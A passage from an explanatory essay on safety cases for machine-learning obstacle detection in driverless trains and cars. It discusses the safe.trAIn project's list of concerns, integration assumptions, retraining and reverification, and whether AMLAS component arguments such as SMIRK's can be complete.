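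| System testing | Hardware issues; operational data issues | Tests on the target hardware, on test tracks and in shadow mode |
| Entire life cycle | Inappropriate transparency for stakeholders | Records and a user manual |
| Not shown to be mitigated | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift | No sufficient evidence |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift | Argument that obstacles will not change significantly |

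The project therefore named methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. It could not show that four concerns, all very important for obstacle detection, were mitigated. Developers need synthetic images because real accidents are rare, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that the gap between synthetic and real images is harmless. To handle corner cases, engineers need a way to find unusual situations within the ODD and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs in service. The project did not address uncertainty. For data drift, a change in the inputs over time, it found monitoring methods in the literature but had not applied them to the train.

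These gaps also weaken evidence for other concerns. To test robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues propose altering real images to simulate bad light or weather. The test supports the safety case only if the network responds to the altered images much as it would to real images of those conditions. Whether it does is the unresolved question about synthetic data. A tally of 17 out of 22 would therefore overstate how much of the argument is secure.

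Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because humans, for example, will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is reasonable for recognising people, but the railway's definition of an obstacle can change. After an accident, an operator might decide that trains must stop for large plastic sheets they previously ignored, so the correct response would change even though the sheets look the same. An earlier paper from the project, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), lists concept drift among the changes to look for in service.

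The method also has no step for calculating how often the train will miss an obstacle. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing the concerns does not give a probability of harm. Engineers still need separate evidence that the system meets safe.trAIn's target of missing about 1% of obstacles. *Reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning* (2022) instead develops probabilistic argument templates for the learned component. ISCaP looks beyond the component and links errors in single frames to crashes.

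### Is integration an ordinary software problem?

Zeller and Schnitzer state that developers can mitigate "integration issues" with well-established practices for safety-critical software. This claim is strongest if integration means connecting the components correctly. A trained network that no longer learns is a file that ordinary software loads and runs. Engineers can specify and test its data formats, units, coordinate systems and deadlines as they would for any other component. Version control can ensure that the train runs the same network that the assessor examined.

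These practices prevent serious faults. If a detector sent distances in centimetres to a planner that expected metres, a person 20 m away would appear to be 2 km away. A simple integration test would find the error. The project also plans separate tests on the target hardware and in the field.

A test of formats, timing and versions would probably have missed several failures described earlier. In Tempe, the path predictor received valid classes and positions but discarded an object's history whenever its class changed. In San Francisco, the collision software received a valid position for a pedestrian's raised leg and inferred a side impact. In the KI-LOK simulation, the sign checker and the safety shield exchanged valid data but were less safe together than the shield alone.

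| Data passed on | What established tests can check | What may remain unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | It is one of the permitted values | How often it changes for the same object |
| Position | Its units and coordinate system are correct | Whether it represents the whole person or only a visible part |
| Empty object list | It arrives on time | Whether it means a clear track or a blocked view |
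| New network version | The approved file is installed | Whether it misses objects for longer than the tracker can bridge |

A defender of the claim could reply that good software practice also covers assumptions. Railway suppliers must already state the conditions under which their components are safe, and a careful hazard analysis could have identified the problem in Tempe. Conventional software can also fail when two teams make different assumptions.

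Assumptions about a perception module's errors are harder to identify when the module is a trained network, because nobody specifies its pattern of errors in advance. Developers discover the pattern through testing, and it can change when they retrain the network. For example, the software team can check an agreed limit on consecutive missed detections, but only after someone has worked out that the tracker needs one. Established practice is therefore enough for the technical connection between the module and the rest of the system, but not for these assumptions.

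Safe.trAIn's own method could address this gap. Engineers could break "integration issues" down into verifiable requirements for each property of the detector's errors that another component relies on. They would then need to test the interface and run closed-loop tests of the combined system.

AMLAS addresses part of the problem in its deployment log, where developers record assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs. Assumptions about how the vehicle uses the network's output enter mainly through the requirements in the first stage. A team that changes only the tracker could overlook these assumptions, because nothing in the network's development has changed.

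### What developers must argue again after retraining

After retraining a perception network, developers can usually reuse the hazards already identified in the safety case, and the requirements derived from them, if the vehicle, its task and its operational design domain (ODD) remain the same. They can also reuse evidence about the labels of unchanged images. New images need their own checks, and adding them can upset the balance of the dataset. Developers have to repeat the tests of the old network because those results do not show how the new one performs.

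Developers also have to keep the verification data independent. Suppose the old network missed 20 people in the verification images, and the developers added those images to the training data. The new network might recognise all 20 because it was trained on those images. The developers can still use the images to check whether the old fault has returned, but they need new images for independent verification.

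SMIRK shows how retraining one component can affect others. Its developers set the detector's confidence threshold to 0.448 using results from one trained version, so a retrained version may need a different threshold. The check for unfamiliar inputs also depends on the original training images. If the developers retrained the detector to recognise people in wheelchairs but left this check unchanged, the check might reject these detections as unfamiliar and prevent braking.

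The deployment stage of AMLAS applies to every update. In the stop sign example, the car needs a compressed version of the network, which stores its weights less precisely. This version may perform worse than the original, so developers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. They also need to test the compressed network with the actual tracker and planner.

Safe.trAIn organised this work as a continuous development process. It adapts MLOps, the practice of combining the development and operation of machine-learning software, to railway safety. Zeller and colleagues expect developers to retrain the network after unexpected behaviour, a change in operating conditions or a change in the law. An update passes through these steps:

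1. Engineers collect data from trains in service, check its quality, and train a new network.
2. They test the network by itself, then combine it with the conventional software and test both in simulation.
3. They repeat the tests on the target hardware.
4. On the railway, the new system first runs in shadow mode. After successful validation, it controls the train in further tests.
5. Engineers update the safety case with the results, and an independent assessor reviews it before the train enters service with the new network.

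The network does not change during operation without an assessment. Reassessment is slow, so railway operators usually update safety-critical software at intervals of months or years.

Automation can speed up parts of the process. Zeller and Schnitzer report that many of the methods can run automatically and add their results to the safety case. Experts still have to interpret some data quality measures, people have to review design decisions, and the assessor has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

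The 2023 description of the process left open how to adapt the safety case automatically when the ODD or data change, and how to reuse earlier results when assessing a changed system. Both affect how much testing is needed. If developers updated the network four times a year and each time collected the 299 new encounters needed to support the 1% target, they would need almost 1,200 a year. Replaying the same recordings takes much less work, but over several updates the developers may tune the network to those recordings.

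New evidence can also require a change to the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not listed this hazard and had to reconsider their analysis. A driverless train could have a similar problem if its detector found a person but reported only the visible arm. Retraining might improve the detector, but engineers would also have to examine how the braking system uses incomplete positions.

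### Can a component argument be complete?

Borg and colleagues describe the safety case for SMIRK's learned component as complete. They followed every stage of AMLAS, supplied all 34 items and published them. Zeller and Schnitzer object that the argument is huge even for such a restricted operational design domain, and that its completeness and level of detail are still unclear. Schnitzer and colleagues add that AMLAS is generic and does not start from the specific weaknesses of AI.

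The list of concerns partly addresses that objection. A team that follows AMLAS might document its data carefully without examining the gap between synthetic and real images. The list makes that omission easier to notice. But it can't prove that nothing is missing, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend extending it when an application reveals new concerns. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that information can be lost when engineers divide a broad concern into measurable goals.

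Paterson and colleagues accept that the component argument in AMLAS is limited in what it can cover, so developers have to combine it with guidance for the whole system, such as ISO 21448 or York's separate method for autonomous systems in complex environments. Paterson and colleagues see SMIRK as useful independent evidence that others can apply AMLAS, but they consider it an open question how to define precise measures for the safety requirements.

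Part of the disagreement is about what "complete" means. A safety case can be complete in the sense that every claim in its template has evidence, and an assessor can check this for SMIRK. It is much harder to show that the claims cover every way the component could contribute to an accident. To show that, engineers need to know how the radar, tracker, planner and driver behave, but a safety case for the component alone can only state assumptions about them.

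A component argument is still useful to a supplier that does not know every vehicle that will use its detector. The supplier can show how the detector performs and list its assumptions, as under ISO 26262. Each manufacturer then has to show that its vehicle meets those assumptions.
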